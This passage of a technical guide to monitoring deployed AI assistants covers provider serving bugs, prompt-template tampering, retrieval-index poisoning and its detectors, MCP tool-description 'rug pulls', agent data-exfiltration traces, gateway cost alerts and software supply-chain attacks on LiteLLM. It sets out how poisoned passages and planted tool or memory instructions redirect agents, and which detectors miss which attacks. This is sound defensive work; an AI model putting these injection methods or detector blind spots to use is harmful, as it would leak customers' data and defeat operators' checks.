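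| Border inputs | Text, temperature near zero | 15 after setup | AUC of 0.90 | About a fifth of endpoints, hidden reasoning |
| Finite-choice audit (Miao and colleagues) | Text from the endpoint and a trusted reference | 250 | High rates for full substitution | Changed settings, providers that recognize the questions |
| Graded live traffic | Stored answers and a grader | 500 graded answers | Fall of about 6.5 points four times in five | Changes in the grader or in customers' questions |

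A sensible schedule is to run border inputs or log-probability tracking every hour and canaries every day. The hourly check detects changes, and the canaries help the team judge whether they matter. If the hourly check raises an alarm, the team can run the full canary set several times and grade an extra sample of live answers.

### Serving bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a provider missing changes in its own models. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation in late August after they had become more frequent and persistent. It found three overlapping bugs:

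- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.
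- Also in late August, new sampling code triggered a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The third bug arose because some operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. Anthropic had worked around one symptom in December 2024. It removed the workaround when it believed it had fixed the cause, and this exposed an error in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. The error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

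Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked samples by hand and released changes to small groups first. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

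The first bug would have been hard to find with canaries too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a set of 200 canaries would include one or two misrouted requests on average, and the pass rate would fall by less than a point even if every misrouted request failed. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message, but some had many. A monitor that reuses one session could stay on a healthy server throughout, so it is better to send canaries from many new sessions.

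Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and switched to an exact search for the most probable tokens. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

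A second round of complaints followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company resolved all three by 20 April and said they did not affect the API, which other companies use to access its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected different users at different times, so the symptoms again varied widely.

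One of these changes, which Willison (2026) quotes from the postmortem, was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Single-question canaries sent to the API would not have detected this. A test would have had to use Claude Code itself, wait more than an hour mid-conversation and then continue for several turns.

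The same limit applies to tampering. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) list three incidents that year in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Tests of xAI's API could have missed all three if only the version on X used the altered prompts.

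## Monitoring prompts, retrieval, tools and gateways

Someone who edits an assistant's system prompt can change its answers without touching the model, as happened with Grok on X. A new document in the retrieval index, a reworded tool description or a gateway upgrade can have the same effect. The team can see each of these parts, so it can check them directly and also test the answers.

| Part | Normal reading | Signal of a fault | Signal of tampering | Check |
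|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | One approved digest per release | An old version still running on some servers | A digest with no reviewed change behind it | Compare the digest at every load with the approved list |
| Retrieval index | Every passage comes from an approved document | Missing passages, or lower similarity scores on most questions | Passages with no approved source, or a new one that appears for unrelated questions | Compare the index with its sources every day, and count retrievals per passage |
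| Tool descriptions | The definition the team approved | A missing tool or unreachable server | A new instruction, argument or host that no one reviewed | Compare definitions before the model sees them |
| Agent behaviour | Familiar tool sequences and destinations | The same call repeated many times | Private data sent to a new destination, or instructions saved to memory | Apply rules to each trace |
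| Gateway | Stable cache reads and cost per request | Fewer cache reads after an upgrade | Spending with no matching application requests | Hourly alerts by gateway version and key |

### Prompt templates

If the application records a digest of the prompt template in each trace, a monitor can send an alert for any digest that is not on the list of reviewed versions. A template should change only at a release, so traces should normally contain one digest, or two while a release is rolling out. Even a small edit, such as deleting "not" from a rule about refunds, changes the digest. People who edit templates should not be able to edit the list, or an insider could approve their own change.

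The application has to compute the digest before it inserts the question and the retrieved passages, because these differ on every request. The monitor must also process the text exactly as the program that made the approved digest did. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared descriptions from a public registry of AI tools with stored hashes, and 34 of 781 comparisons wrongly reported a change because the program that stored the hashes had first stripped whitespace from the text and the checking program had not.

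An old digest on one server usually means a rollout failed there. If a digest is unknown, the team can check the audit log to find who made the edit. A second digest, taken of the template's fixed text as it leaves the gateway, shows whether any software along the way altered it. Digests can't show whether an approved edit was good, so the team should also run its canary prompts after every release.

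### The retrieval index

The indexer splits each document into passages, and each passage should carry the identifier and digest of its source document. If the company published six help pages yesterday and the indexer split them into 40 passages, but the index grew by 43, the team needs to explain the other three. Comparing the index with the published pages also finds pages that never reached the index and passages from pages the company has since withdrawn, both of which are more likely to be faults than tampering.

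An index also stops working properly if the application switches to a different embedding model. The database will normally report an error if the two models produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, but if the dimensions match, the search still returns passages that are nearly random. The team can check for this by re-embedding 100 stored passages each day and comparing the new vectors with the stored ones. Each pair's cosine similarity should be almost exactly 1, the value for vectors that point in the same direction.

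The team can also test the distribution of similarity scores between questions and passages for drift, like any other feature. A drop across most questions suggests a mismatched model or a change in what customers ask. A fixed set of test questions distinguishes the two, because changes in what customers ask don't affect its scores. Unusually high scores on a few questions can mean that someone wrote a passage to match them.

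A planted passage can also appear for many unrelated questions. If an index holds $N$ passages and the application retrieves $k$ per question, the average passage appears for a share $k/N$ of questions. With 2,000 passages and five per question, that is 0.25%. A passage that appears for 20% of questions, 80 times the average, is a hub.

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe a scanner that looks for such hubs. It runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears, with extra weight for high positions. It then measures how far each item's rate $h_i$ is from the median. The usual form of this score is

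$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mathrm{median}(h)}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(h)}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. A few extreme hubs would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so partly hide themselves, but they barely affect the MAD. The scanner also measures how evenly an item's appearances spread across topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Planted hubs aimed at all topics scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

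In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten along with ten false alarms. On a million ordinary web passages, no item scored above 10, while planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored 13 to 17. If staff had reviewed the top 0.1% of those passages, they would still have had to read 1,000 harmless ones, so a fixed score is a better threshold once the team knows the normal range of its own scores.

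Habler and colleagues mixed 15 harmless general hubs with ten planted ones aimed at a single topic. The harmless hubs filled the review list, but a scan restricted to queries on that topic found all ten planted ones. The card company should therefore scan refunds, disputes and lost cards separately. It will have harmless hubs too, such as a contact page, so a new passage that immediately becomes a hub is more suspicious than an old hub.

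### Detecting poisoned documents

Most research on this problem concerns attackers who plant documents to force a chosen answer to a chosen question. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), five planted texts per question produced the chosen answer 97% of the time, in a database with 2,681,468 clean texts. A monitor that tracks only the size of the database would not detect so small an addition. The paper also found that two early defences, paraphrasing the text and checking for high perplexity, were not enough. Text has high perplexity when a language model assigns it a low probability. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that perplexity filters also deleted a large amount of clean content.

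Classifiers that read one document at a time have trouble detecting well-written poisoned documents. One such classifier in *RAGuard* (2026) caught only 22% to 23% of poisoned documents in a test on general-knowledge questions, with a precision of about 85%. The test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents, so that precision implies that the classifier flagged about 4% of the clean ones. At these rates, if ten of the 2,000 passages in the company's index were poisoned, the classifier would flag about two of them along with 80 clean ones.

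Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, compare documents with each other instead. Attackers often plant several similar documents for the same question so that the search retrieves more than one. The method works in three steps:

1. Embed every document and link it to the ten most similar ones.
2. Keep only links whose similarity exceeds $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the links.
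3. Flag every group of three or more documents that all remain linked to each other.

Across six databases, the method flagged an average of 1.9% of clean documents. It missed an average of 5.7% of PoisonedRAG documents when the attacker didn't know the retrieval system and 34.2% when the attacker did. For attackers who knew the system, the miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 72.6% depending on the database.

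Jin and colleagues remove flagged documents automatically and found little harm to the answers, because other documents in their databases repeated the same facts. A company's refund policy may appear on only one page, so a person should review flagged passages before anything is removed. If 1.9% are flagged, the reviewer would read about 38 of the 2,000 passages, probably including several versions of the same policy. The method can't detect a single planted document, because it only flags groups of at least three.

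Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, test a monitor that checks the retrieved passages for suspicious wording and contradictions, and then checks whether they support the answer. Its results depended heavily on how the attacker had changed the text:

- Added instructions to the model: 100% detected
- Added contradictions: 53%
- Subtle false qualifications: 20%
- Swapped names or numbers: 0%

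Each test had only about 15 poisoned cases, so the middle figures are rough. In a run that mixed all four types, the monitor detected 40% of the poisoned cases and raised no false alarms on 85 clean ones, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method for finding which retrieved words most influence the answer. The method detected over 90% of poisoned cases in nearly all settings and can also identify the answer the attacker wanted. According to the paper, tuning can keep false alarms below 10%. At 10,000 questions a day, that could still mean hundreds of false alarms, so the method is better suited to investigating a suspicious answer than to checking every request.

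The table summarizes these results. Jin and colleagues ran PromptGuard, DataSentinel and CleanBase on the same databases, but the other figures come from different tests. PromptGuard and DataSentinel are general detectors of instructions hidden in text.

| Detector | What it examines | Poisoned content detected | Clean content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier in *RAGuard* | Each document alone | 22–23% | About 4% |
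| PromptGuard | Each document alone | 64% of PoisonedRAG, attacker without knowledge of the system | 27.9% |
| DataSentinel | Each document alone | 1.6% of the same | 0.4% |
| CleanBase | Similarity between documents | 94% of the same | 1.9% |
| Monitor by Giri and colleagues | Retrieved passages and the answer | 40% of a mixture | None of 85 |
| Token influence | The words behind an answer | Over 90% in nearly all settings | Below 10% with tuning |

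Content detectors can miss swapped numbers, which is a serious problem for a card company. If someone changes the deadline for disputing a payment from 60 days to 6, the sentence still reads normally. A document digest detects that edit every time, because the text no longer matches the approved page. Digests don't help if the attacker edits the page through the approved publishing process, or if the index includes outside websites that no one at the company reviews. Content detectors are most useful for those sources.

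### Tool descriptions

Many assistants get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server, often run by another company, sends the application a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model uses this text to decide which tool to call, so a sentence added to a description can change what the assistant does.

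A server can change a tool after a customer has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) calls a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull" and says it works because applications usually remember an approval by the tool's name and don't check the full definition again. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined eight MCP applications, development kits and scanners at the end of September 2026. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for new approval when a tool began to accept more arguments. One scanner, mcp-scan, had hashed only the description, so it missed changes to the schema.

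A changed tool definition is weak evidence of tampering because most changes are harmless. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. The share of working remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks, so a tool usually goes missing because of a fault or a closed service.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an application can tell a routine move from a takeover. A scan of the code from 14,353 servers found no obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though the text patterns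 it used would miss disguised ones.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the team has to collect them from the servers. The team's gateway or application can request the tool list at the start of each session and whenever the server announces a change. It then hashes each complete definition and hides any tool whose digest is not on the approved list. Kraishan also recommends recording the server's host and the digests of its packages. Together, these checks cover most of the changes that *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, lists under rug pulls: rewritten descriptions, redirected endpoints, altered code and compromised dependencies. They can't detect new code on a remote server if the definition stays the same.

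Reviewing every change takes time. Ameur and colleagues applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 servers and counted how often each would ask for new approval:

| Rule | Requests for approval | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| Any change to the schema | 1,197 | The above, and rewritten descriptions |
| The schema may allow the agent to do more | 645 | The above, and schema changes that only restrict the tool |
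| Earlier calls would no longer work | 617 | 412 changes that allowed the agent to do more |

The last rule is the usual test of whether a software update is compatible, but it is a poor security check. A new optional argument doesn't break earlier calls, but in one real update that argument was a web address to which the tool could send data.

The 645-request rule is efficient for arguments, but it doesn't cover descriptions, where an attacker would put instructions for the model. The card company should therefore compare complete definitions. The 2,004 requests come from 565 updates, an average of 3.5 each, and a reviewer can read all the requests from one update as a single list of changes. Bharti similarly recommends checking again whenever a description's hash changes and checking everything periodically. Checking only the servers that had changed most in the past missed most of the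 later description changes.

### Agent behaviour

Digests can't reveal a tool whose behavior has changed while its definition stayed the same, or a customer's message that contains hidden instructions. Both can lead the assistant to make unusual tool calls, which the team may see in the traces.

One simple method is to list every pair of consecutive tool calls in the baseline and send an alert for any new pair. If a pair is absent from a baseline of 50,000 pairs, its true rate is probably below 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. An assistant that produces 30,000 pairs a day could still produce that one legitimately once or twice a day, so a new pair justifies reading the trace but not blocking the request.

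A more specific rule targets data theft. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes three-stage attacks in which the agent takes in outside content, collects private data and then discloses it. The team can label each tool by the stages it makes possible and search for traces that contain all three in that order. For example, the assistant might open a web page, look up a customer's payments and send an email. This sequence can be legitimate, so the rule should also check the destination. An email to the address in the customer's record is normal, but one to an address that appears only on the web page should be blocked immediately.

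A tool call to a new destination should trigger a separate alert. The application can extract web hosts, email addresses and account numbers from tool arguments and compare them with those it has used before. There will always be new customer addresses, so the application should check those against customer records instead.

Loops are more often faults. An agent that gets an error may repeat the same call with the same arguments until it reaches a limit. If 99% of requests normally need fewer than 10 steps, the team could set an alert at 20 steps and stop the request at 30. It should also count the gateway's automatic retries, because they don't always appear in the agent's steps. Retries were part of the LiteLLM memory failure in September 2026.

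Some agents save notes to a long-term memory and read them in later sessions. An instruction planted in that memory can affect requests long after the original trace, even for other customers if they share the memory. Each note should therefore carry the identifier of the trace that produced it, so that the team can delete every note from a given trace. The team should also review notes that contain instructions, web addresses or text from outside documents.

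These checks show only what the assistant sends to a tool. If a remote server keeps a copy of the data, the company's traces won't show it, so the best protection is to send each tool only the fields it needs.

### Cost and cache figures

A gateway's billing figures can reveal a change that leaves every answer correct, such as the LiteLLM caching fault described earlier, which affected Claude Code sessions on Amazon Bedrock from 4 to 10 July 2026. The cache hit rate reportedly fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45% in warm sessions, where the provider has already processed part of the conversation.

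The provider reuses stored text only up to the first difference between a new request and an earlier one. Claude Code had begun adding system messages in the middle of conversations, about once every three turns, and LiteLLM moved each one to the start of the request. This changed the start of the request, so the provider had to reprocess the conversation that followed.

LiteLLM gives the price of reading a token from the cache as 0.1 times the normal input price and the price of writing one as 1.25 times, for storage of five minutes. If a share $h$ of input tokens comes from the cache and the provider writes the rest to it, the average price per token is

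$$c(h) = 0.1h + 1.25(1-h)$$

This gives 0.215 at a hit rate of 90%, 0.73 at 45% and 0.96 at 25%. Input cost is thus multiplied by 3.4 when the hit rate falls from 90% to 45%, and by 4.5 when it falls to 25%. If input had made up half of the original bill, the total would be 2.2 to 2.7 times as high, which matches the two- to threefold rise customers reported.

An alert on the share of input tokens read from the cache would have fired on the first day. The alert should cover only warm turns, because the first turn of a session has little to reuse, and it should track each gateway version separately. Suppose the share is normally 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between sessions. The average over 50 sessions then has a standard error of 2.8 points. A threshold of 80% is 3.5 standard errors below normal, so false alarms would be rare. Even the smallest reported fall, to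 45%, would trigger the alert once the new version had handled 50 sessions.

A customer noticed the higher spending and lower cache rates on 6 July and reported them on 8 July. LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. An alert on daily spending could also have fired on the first full day, but cost per warm turn is a less ambiguous measure because heavier use would have raised daily spending too.

LiteLLM had tested the original change with single-turn requests, which have no earlier conversation to reuse. It now runs weekly tests with longer sessions and checks cache reads, cache writes, response times, errors and spending against a baseline. An operator can do the same by including a few conversations of ten or more turns among its canaries.

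A fall in cache reads doesn't show who caused it. An attacker who made the gateway insert different text at the front of every request would also cause one. If the attacker inserted the same sentence each time, the cache rate would dip only briefly, because the provider would soon cache the new version. The template digest is a better check for that kind of edit. Cost is stronger evidence of a stolen gateway key, which may lead to spending on unfamiliar models, at unusual hours or without matching application traces.

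The cost figures can also be wrong. When LiteLLM's online price list failed in January 2026, older versions of the package lost track of costs for newer models, so spending on those models could have risen without showing on the cost dashboard. The team should set alerts on token counts as well as money, and on any request that uses tokens but has no recorded cost. They should also compare the gateway's figures with the provider's bill, as described earlier, because an attacker who controls the gateway can falsify its figures. Gateway software can itself be a target, as it was in October 2026, when LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version.

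## Verifying that the served artifact is the approved one

An attacker who controls the gateway can alter a template and make the gateway report the approved digest, so the team has to verify the gateway software too. The team also has to verify the fraud model's weights and the container that serves them. The usual checks cover an artifact's path from the stored file to the running service.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
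|---|---|---|
| Digest | The bytes match a value that someone recorded earlier | Who made the file, and whether it is safe |
| Signature | Someone with the signer's key or identity signed these bytes | Whether an attacker was using that key or identity |
| Provenance attestation | A particular build service made the file from the recorded inputs | Whether those were the right inputs |
| Admission check | The container met the company's policy when it started | Anything the container loads later |
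| Repeated check | The running copies still match the approved list | Changes in memory, and machines that report false values |

### Digests

SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value, so a match means the bytes are identical. Hashing also takes little time, less than two and a half minutes for a 140 GB model at 1 GB per second.

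The check is reliable only if the recorded digest is correct. If a deployment script downloads the file and its expected digest from the same server, an attacker who controls that server can replace both. The company should therefore use the digest from its own release inventory. It should also hash the copy that the server will load and keep that copy on read-only storage, because someone could otherwise swap the file after the check and before the server loads it.

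Container tags are a common weak point because the publisher can move a tag such as "latest" to a different image at any time. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis*, from the French site Menow, points out that finding "latest" in a deployment file does not show which image actually started. If the file specifies a digest, the cluster always fetches the same image.

### Signatures

A publisher signs a file's digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This lets the card company accept a new release whose digest it has never seen. A valid signature doesn't prove that a release is the approved one, because an old version with a known security flaw keeps its valid signature. The company therefore still needs its own list of approved versions.

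Stored private keys can leak. Sigstore, an open-source signing project under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), offers "keyless" signing, which replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one:

1. The signer proves an identity, such as an email address or a particular build workflow.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key for about ten minutes.
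3. The signing tool, cosign, signs the digest and adds an entry to a public append-only log.
4. The tool discards the private key.

Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own identity, so a policy that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's. The company has to specify whose signature it expects. Publishers can also search the public log for unauthorized signatures made in their name.

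A model usually consists of many files, including several weight files, a tokenizer and settings. The OpenSSF model-signing specification, published in 2025, covers them all with one separate signature file. The signed statement lists the name and digest of every file, so verification fails if one has changed or is missing. The publisher can sign with a stored key, an ordinary certificate or Sigstore. The company should also reject any file not listed in the signed statement, since an added script can be as harmful as a changed weight file.

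SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* quotes a warning from OWASP, a software security foundation, that most models come without signatures or bills of materials. When a signature is missing, the company can sign the files itself after reviewing them. Checking that signature would reveal later changes to the files, but would not show where they came from.

### Build provenance

A signature on a package doesn't show how the publisher made it. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of the build, which usually includes the output's digest, the build service, the workflow, and the source repository and commit. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an OpenSSF specification for these records. Its build levels increase the cost of forging one:

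- Level 1 requires a provenance record, which may be unsigned.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing keys away from the build steps, so that a malicious step can't forge the record.

None of the SLSA build levels requires the source code to be harmless. If an attacker adds malicious code to the right repository, a level 3 build service will accurately record that it built the package from that repository. Version 1.2 of SLSA, released in late 2025, added a separate source track for how a project protects and reviews its code.

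The company also has to check what the record contains. For each package, it should write down the expected build service, workflow and repository, and reject any record whose values don't match exactly. A rule that only requires valid provenance would accept a package from a stranger's repository.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, with their versions and often their digests. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and details such as which base model a fine-tuned model was built from. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX added support for machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in 2024.

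A bill of materials is its producer's statement, and it can be incomplete or false. Its main use is to find affected systems quickly. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that customers could have received a malicious version indirectly, through an agent framework or tool server that depended on LiteLLM without pinning its version. A company with a searchable bill of materials for every running image can find such copies in minutes. It should generate the list from the finished image, because a list made from source code describes what the build should have installed, which may differ from what the image contains.

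### Admission and repeated checks

In Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, an admission controller can check each container before it starts and reject any that doesn't meet the team's policy. The policy might require an image digest from the approved list, a signature from a named identity and provenance from a named repository.

The team should test the policy by trying to deploy an unsigned image, because administrators often exempt parts of the cluster, and some controllers are set to let containers start when the checking service is down. Admission checks usually cover only the image, so if the fraud model's server downloads its weights after it starts, the server has to verify the weights before loading them.

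An admission check doesn't examine containers that were already running when the policy changed, so a scheduled job should list the digest of every running image and the digest each model server computed for its weights, then compare both with the approved list. The comparison also finds failed rollouts. If one of 50 servers still has last month's weights, it handles about 2% of payments, too few to change the fraud team's averages noticeably.

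Files inside a container can change after it starts, so the team should make the container's file system read-only where possible. The team should also collect image digests from the cluster rather than from the containers, because an attacker inside a container can falsify the digest it reports. An attacker who controls the whole machine can also falsify the digests the cluster reports.

### Files that can run code

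Some model files contain executable instructions as well as data. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, includes instructions for rebuilding each object, which can call other functions. Loading a pickle file can therefore run any code its creator chose. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, traditionally saved models using pickle. A signed pickle file carries the same risk if the signer was careless or an attacker used the signer's account.

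Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores only tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and then the numbers. A program can load the weights without executing anything from the file. The format doesn't protect the weights from being changed, so a file with altered weights loads normally.

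The files stored with the weights can also carry risks. A model's folder may contain Python code that the loading software runs if a setting allows it. It may also contain a chat template, which arranges messages into the text the model reads. An edited template can add an instruction to every conversation. The team should disable custom code where it can and include all these files in the signed list.

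PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode that allows only certain functions, and version 2.6 made it the default in January 2025. A flaw disclosed later allowed code to run even in restricted mode in versions before 2.6. Safetensors is therefore still the better choice, with restricted loading as an extra layer of protection. Converting an old pickle file usually means loading it once, which the team should do on an isolated machine with no credentials.

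File scanners read a pickle file's instructions without executing them and look for calls to dangerous functions, such as those that start programs or open network connections. They are good at finding known patterns but can miss a dangerous function that isn't on their list, or a file in an unusual archive format. They can also miss harmful instructions in a damaged file that they can't finish reading. Python may still run those instructions, because it executes the file in order and may reach them before the damage. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged, partly for these reasons.

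A scanner that permits only known safe functions is safer than one that blocks known bad ones, though it will reject more harmless models. If the scanner cannot read a file, the team should treat the scan as failed. No scanner of this kind can assess the weights, so a clean result does not rule out a model trained to misbehave.

### Changes in memory

A server can verify a model file and still run different weights, because the copy in memory can change after the check. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called GPUHammer. They ran code on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the target model and repeatedly accessed certain rows of the GPU's memory. This disturbed neighbouring rows enough to change single bits, an effect called Rowhammer. On an Nvidia RTX A6000 they produced eight bit flips, and a single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy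 from 80% to 0.1%.

One bit can matter this much because of how computers store weights. In the 16-bit format known as FP16, an ordinary number has the value

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times \left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

where $s$, $e$ and $f$ are groups of bits. If the highest bit of $e$ changes from 0 to 1, $e$ increases by 16, which multiplies the number by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can overwhelm everything else in its layer.

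The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. Nvidia recommended switching it on. On the A6000, the researchers found that ECC slowed machine learning inference by up to 10% and reduced usable memory by 6.25%, or 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. ECC can't always repair multiple flipped bits. The attacker's code must also run on the same GPU, so the company can avoid the attack by not sharing GPUs with people it doesn't trust. The researchers found no flips on the two other GPU models they tested, and some newer GPUs have built-in error correction.

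An attack that flips bits in GPU memory doesn't change the model file's digest. A drop in accuracy to 0.1% would show up immediately in canary prompts or fraud scores, but a flip in a less important weight might not. The team can monitor the GPU's count of corrected memory errors, which should normally be close to zero. A rise more often means failing hardware than an attack, but the team should move the model to another GPU in either case.

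The server can also copy its weights back from the GPU every few hours and hash them. Serving software often rearranges or compresses weights as it loads them, so the team has to record a separate digest immediately after loading. At 25 GB per second, copying a 140 GB model takes about six seconds, plus the time to hash it.

### Hardware attestation

Most checks depend on software that an attacker with full control of the machine could alter. Hardware attestation instead uses a key inside the processor or a security chip to report what the machine loaded. Each stage of startup hashes the next one before running it, and the chip adds the hash to a register that works like the hash chain for logs. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. The company sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the register's value, and the company compares that value with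 the one it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old response. Some processors and GPUs also encrypt a workload's memory and attest to that protection, which matters when the company rents machines from a cloud provider.

Attestation covers only what the startup process measured. If nothing measures the model weights, a correct report provides no information about them. The report usually describes the state at loading, so a program compromised an hour later can still produce a correct one. The company also needs to know the expected measurement in advance, and each firmware or driver update changes it.

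Attackers can also target the hardware itself. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a device to its memory connections and extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems (an attack called TEE.fail). The attacker could then sign a false report. Attestation is therefore more useful against remote intruders than against people with physical access to the server, such as the building's owner.

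### LiteLLM in March 2026

Two attacks on the LiteLLM gateway, seven months apart, show how these checks work in practice. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public index from which most Python software installs packages. The versions were available from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

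The attackers used PyPI credentials to upload the LiteLLM packages directly, bypassing the project's build system, so the source repository had no matching release. They did not change LiteLLM's source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on the Mozilla.ai blog, presents the attack as a mismatch between source code and distributed packages. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build installed pinned versions of its dependencies.

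Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the credential theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so it received a compromised one. All its build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived publishing passwords stored there.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials*.

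LiteLLM recorded the digests of 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images, compared the contents of each with the matching source commit, and found them all clean. It also began signing its images with cosign in version 1.83.0. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, lists further measures, including releases through a private repository and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which accepts uploads from a named build workflow without a stored password.

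### How the October attack unfolded

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. LiteLLM's first updates that day suggested that the attacker had found employees' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, possibly after exploiting a recently patched vulnerability. Its final analysis, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, replaced that explanation with a longer chain of events:

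1. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. LiteLLM soon noticed, removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full access to every repository, with no further two-factor checks.
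3. The attacker added build jobs to branches of internal repositories to collect the secrets available there, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a different repository, through an ordinary change request. Nobody approved it, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the branch protection and pushed the change directly.
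5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Step 5 would normally have failed because a release needed approval from the account tied to the office laptop. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could ship bug fixes more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention in the audit logs.

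The substitute repository was called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. Help Net Security reports that this name appeared in the container image's build record. According to LiteLLM's early report, the attacker also used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs. The official source tag for version 1.107.0 never contained the malware.

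The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, or 104 minutes. The container tags "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20, or 154 minutes. LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00. Removing the images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the container registry. Customers who used its private enterprise registry were not affected.

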